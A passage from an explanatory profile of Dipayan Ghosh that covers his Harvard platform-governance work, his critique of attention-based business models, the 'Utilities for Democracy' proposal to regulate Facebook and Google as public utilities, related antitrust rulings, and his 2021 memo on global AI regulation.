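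Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of Facebook advertising, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*. They removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the vote and detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to the parties' own supporters, who needed little persuading.

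In survey experiments, Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that targeting messages to people's characteristics could persuade them more than sending everyone the same message, though mainly on one of the two policies tested. Using more than one characteristic had no detectable added benefit, which counts against the idea that a very detailed profile makes an advertiser especially able to sway a voter.

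None of these studies can exclude a very small effect, and even that could have mattered in 2016, when Trump won by about 78,000 votes across three states. The studies also don't measure every harm that concerned Ghosh and Scott, such as a gradual loss of agreement about basic facts. Ghosh told Frontline that the Russians had not used targeting effectively in 2016, and that he was more worried about what they would learn to do next.

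## What has he done and argued at Harvard?

Ghosh was a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy by January 2018, when the center co-published "Digital Deceit". He helped to run the center's Digital Platforms & Democracy project. In the publication list on the project's web page, he is listed as a research fellow in October 2018 and a senior fellow by April 2020.

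He also taught at Harvard Law School. UConn Engineering lists him as a Lecturer on Law who taught the economics of internet monopolization. Only biographical notes mention this post, and none gives the years he held it.

### The Digital Platforms & Democracy Project

The project ran from 2018 to 2021, according to the Shorenstein Center. In April 2019 its staff published a report under the name "Platform Accountability Project", so the project probably took its later name after that. Its members thought that existing rules and agencies did not suit internet companies, and that new rules should treat data as a source of market power.

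The center's page lists only one co-director, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the Title II rules in 2015. But *New Recommendations to the Biden Administration*, a March 2021 press release from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also calls Ghosh co-director, so the two probably shared the job. Neither source names a founder. The other fellows were Philip Verveer, a former senior counsel to the FCC, and Gene Kimmelman, a former head of the consumer group Public Knowledge.

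The center lists 14 publications. Ghosh wrote one alone and two with Ben Scott. He also contributed to *Big Tech and Democracy*, a report on the role of Congress with 17 named authors, including Belei and Bush.

Members proposed different regulators. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) argued for a new federal agency for digital platforms. Seven months later, Ghosh joined researchers from New York University and Harvard in recommending a new regulatory structure at the FTC instead. His group also wanted to amend Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, and to require full disclosure for all advertisements, not just political ones. A new agency could hire specialists and write rules for this one industry, but the FTC already had staff and investigations under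 way. Congress had enacted neither plan when Biden left office.

From the 2020–21 academic year, the project's fellows also belonged to the Kennedy School's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government. The March 2021 release lists that center as the contact for interviews with Ghosh, and an undated Tech Policy Press author note names it as the project's only home. The project may have continued there after the Shorenstein Center ended its part.

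Ghosh's current job is unclear. Several undated biographies call him co-director, but they may be out of date. The March 2021 release is the last dated announcement that gives him the title. An InfluenceWatch profile that cites web pages consulted in April 2022 also called him co-director, though those pages may have been out of date too. The Shorenstein Center's staff page describes his work there in the past tense, but it also says he was at Facebook "until recently", so most of its text must date from around 2018.

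### *Terms of Disservice*

In *Terms of Disservice: How Silicon Valley Is Destructive by Design* (2020), Ghosh argues that the harms of large platforms follow from a business model built on collecting data, holding people's attention and shutting out competitors. He made much of the same argument in *Disinformation and the Business of the Consumer Internet* (2022), a review essay for the Social Science Research Council.

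He begins with how internet companies make money. Netflix charges a subscription, so it can profit from a customer who watches one film a month. Facebook sells advertising, so each extra minute someone spends there gives it more space to sell and more data about that person. It can use the data to choose the next post and advertisement. Better choices keep people there longer, which produces more data. Ghosh calls such services "dialogical" because they keep responding to what the user does.

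Growth strengthens this loop. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect, so it is hard for a newcomer to attract users. Ghosh adds that the large companies have copied smaller rivals, bought others and pushed users of one service onto another. He thinks a social network run without these practices would probably fail because it could not earn enough to challenge the leaders.

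The last step of the argument, that a platform that profits from attention helps spread disinformation, is one Ghosh and Scott had already made in "Digital Deceit". The essay adds that falsehood has the advantage because an invented story can be as startling as its inventor likes, while a reporter is limited to what happened. Ghosh concludes that companies cannot solve the problem by moderating themselves, because doing so would hurt their income. As in his doctoral work on smart meters, he wants government to change the incentives.

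The evidence for this last step is mixed. Ghosh cites Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of MIT, who found that false stories spread faster and further than true ones on Twitter. But their data ran from 2006 to 2017, and for most of that time Twitter showed posts in the order people wrote them. The result is therefore better evidence of what people like to share than of what algorithms promote.

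For three months in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with posts in time order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as Ghosh's account would predict. However, they saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Facebook was taking unusual steps against misinformation around the 2020 election, so its ranking may spread more of it at other times. Still, the experiment gives much stronger support to Ghosh's claim that ranking holds attention than to his claim that it spreads falsehood.

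### *Utilities for Democracy*

Ghosh's most detailed proposal for regulation is *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020), which he wrote for the Brookings Institution with Josh Simons, a fellow at Harvard's center for ethics. They argue that the government should regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities, meaning private companies with special duties because the public depends on them.

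People usually associate utilities with natural monopolies, markets that one company can serve more cheaply than several. For example, a second set of power lines along every street would be wasteful. In *Democratizing the platforms*, Pickard (2022) names high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects as causes of natural monopoly, but adds that a public utility does not have to be a natural monopoly.

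Simons and Ghosh agree, and rely on an older and broader idea. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap what warehouses charged to store grain, because these businesses were "affected with a public interest". In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark counted flood prevention, radio and even public health among public utilities.

Their case for adding Facebook and Google has three parts:

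1. The two companies' algorithms have become infrastructure for public debate. A Google search for "home" gave one of the writers almost 24 billion results, and a typical Facebook user had thousands of posts waiting. Hardly anyone looks far down such a list, so whoever orders it largely decides what people see.
2. Ordering it involves political choices. When Donald Trump wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" during the 2020 protests in Minneapolis, Twitter hid the post behind a notice and Facebook left it up. People disagree about which company was right.
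3. In a democracy, the public should be able to hold anyone with that much power to account. Simons and Ghosh object to Facebook's control even if its decisions are good ones, because nobody outside the company has a say in them.

They propose four kinds of duty, and expect that Congress would have to legislate for them.

**Public values.** The companies would have to respect equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy. Simons and Ghosh give the example of a model that predicts how likely someone is to click on an advertisement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has advertisements for a lower-paid job and a higher-paid job. Women have clicked on the first 3 percent of the time and the second 2 percent, while men have clicked on the first 2 percent of the time and the second 3 percent. If the platform shows each person the advertisement they are more likely to click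 on, this small difference in past behaviour leads to every woman seeing the lower-paid job and every man seeing the higher-paid one.

With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, that method brings 60 clicks. If the platform instead shows each advertisement to half of the women and half of the men, it gets 50. The fairer method brings a sixth fewer clicks. They quote Senator Mark Warner, who called this kind of loss "an acceptable cost" for jobs, credit and housing.

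The government has since obtained something similar without a utility law. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department case over housing discrimination, then built a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with those eligible to see it and corrects for differences by sex and estimated race. This shows that the duty is workable, but also that existing civil rights law can impose part of it. Simons and Ghosh themselves think the FTC could impose many of these duties with its existing powers.

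Simons and Ghosh propose different kinds of transparency for different audiences. Citizens would get a plain explanation of what each system is designed to do, with statistics on its results. Regulators could ask for training data and technical details, and approved researchers could get anonymized data. Simons and Ghosh answer the objection that machine learning is too opaque to explain by saying that people need to know its effects, and that the companies need not publish their code. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 now imposes similar duties on very large platforms.

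The companies would put firewalls between their advertising business and the staff who govern public debate, much as newspapers try to keep advertisers away from editors.

**Democratic governance.** Citizen juries would help decide disputed questions, such as how to treat political advertising or harmful political speech. Citizens would also hold monthly recorded discussions, called "mini-publics", on topics agreed between regulators and company executives. The proposal leaves open whether a company would have to follow a jury's decision.

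The Knight First Amendment Institute's *From private bads to public goods* makes a parallel case for utility regulation and includes Amazon.

### Objections to the utility proposal

The most serious obstacle is constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Simons and Ghosh compare ranking algorithms to an editor choosing the front page, which helps the companies' case. They try to avoid having agencies dictate how to govern debate by imposing procedures instead, but a compulsory jury on political speech would still be hard to defend in court. Rules against discrimination in job advertisements would be easier to defend. The Court left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

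The definition is also very broad. Simons and Ghosh would cover companies that shape "the fundamental terms of citizens' common life", which could describe a television network or a large bank. The Supreme Court stopped treating businesses "affected with a public interest" as a separate class in 1934, when it upheld New York's control of milk prices, and the phrase has not helped much since then in deciding which companies to regulate. Simons and Ghosh answer that a company's duties should depend on the kind of infrastructure it controls, which is sensible but leaves legislators to work out most of the details.

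Another worry is that regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain, because large companies can afford to comply and new ones cannot. The writer Cory Doctorow made this point about content rules in general in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities”?* (2020). A law that applied only to Facebook and Google would avoid much of this problem. Simons and Ghosh want stronger antitrust law, which protects competition, as well as utility regulation. They would have courts presume that a dominant platform's purchase of another company harms competition unless the platform showed otherwise.

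Simons and Ghosh disclose that Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook at the time and that both Facebook and Google gave money to Brookings. The money is weak grounds for suspicion, because the proposal would burden both companies. However, the proposal would leave both companies intact when some politicians wanted to break them up.

### The monopoly claim in court

Ghosh went further in his interview with the Columbia Journalism Review than in the paper. He called Facebook "a dominant monopoly" in social media and web-based messaging, with more than half of the relevant markets and up to 90 percent of some. He argued that it had harmed innovation, quality and price, with the price being users' data and attention. He also thought Facebook and Google might be natural monopolies, because network effects can create barriers that smaller companies cannot overcome.

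In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90 percent of American queries. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta restricted these contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but he did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The payments are some evidence against the idea that Google is a natural monopoly, because a company that nobody could challenge would have little reason to spend so much to keep its position.

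The FTC, however, lost its case against Facebook's parent company, Meta. In November 2025 another federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. The outcome depended on which services counted as competitors. The FTC had defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as the main rival to Facebook and Instagram. Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube, partly because people spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends.

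Meta's market share depends heavily on whether TikTok and YouTube are counted. In a hypothetical example where people spend 40 minutes on Meta's services, 10 on Snapchat and 50 on TikTok and YouTube, Meta has 80 percent of the market as the FTC defined it and 40 percent as the judge did.

The ruling does not show that Ghosh was wrong in 2020, because Boasberg considered whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, not five years earlier, and the FTC had not accused Meta of monopolizing messaging. The agency appealed in January 2026. But TikTok's success counts against the claim that newcomers cannot overcome the barriers. Simons and Ghosh had been more careful, warning that the case against Facebook would have to deal with "the difficult question" of defining its market.

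The ruling need not defeat the utility proposal, which does not require a monopoly. TikTok may even support Ghosh's broader argument. It entered the market with the same model of data collection, ranking and advertising, and it increased competition for attention, so competition alone may not reduce the harms he describes. But that makes it hard to see why the duties should apply to Facebook and Google and not to TikTok.

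### Global rules for AI

In June 2021 Ghosh and three co-authors turned to international policy in a memo to the Biden administration, *Enabling Responsible U.S. Leadership on Global AI Regulation* (Abecassis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). They urged the United States to invest in the main multilateral forums where governments discuss regulating digital technology, and to work with like-minded governments on a shared digital rights agenda that would address how commercial algorithms affect people in America and abroad.

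They thought earlier American policy, including a 2019 executive order on AI, had focused on national security and competitiveness and neglected international governance. They also asked the government to consider people outside Washington and the developed world, where almost all of the debate took place. They feared that without common rules the internet could become a "splinternet", divided into national or regional parts with different rules.

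American policy moved towards this position and then away from it. In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for helping developing countries gain access to the technology. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In September 2025 the Trump administration told the UN that it rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. Nothing indicates that the memo influenced the earlier policy.

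Ghosh's latest dated statement on AI seems to be his February 2022 essay, in which he discusses the machine learning that platforms use to rank posts, target advertisements and detect disinformation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public later that year, and no statement from him about them seems to be readily available.
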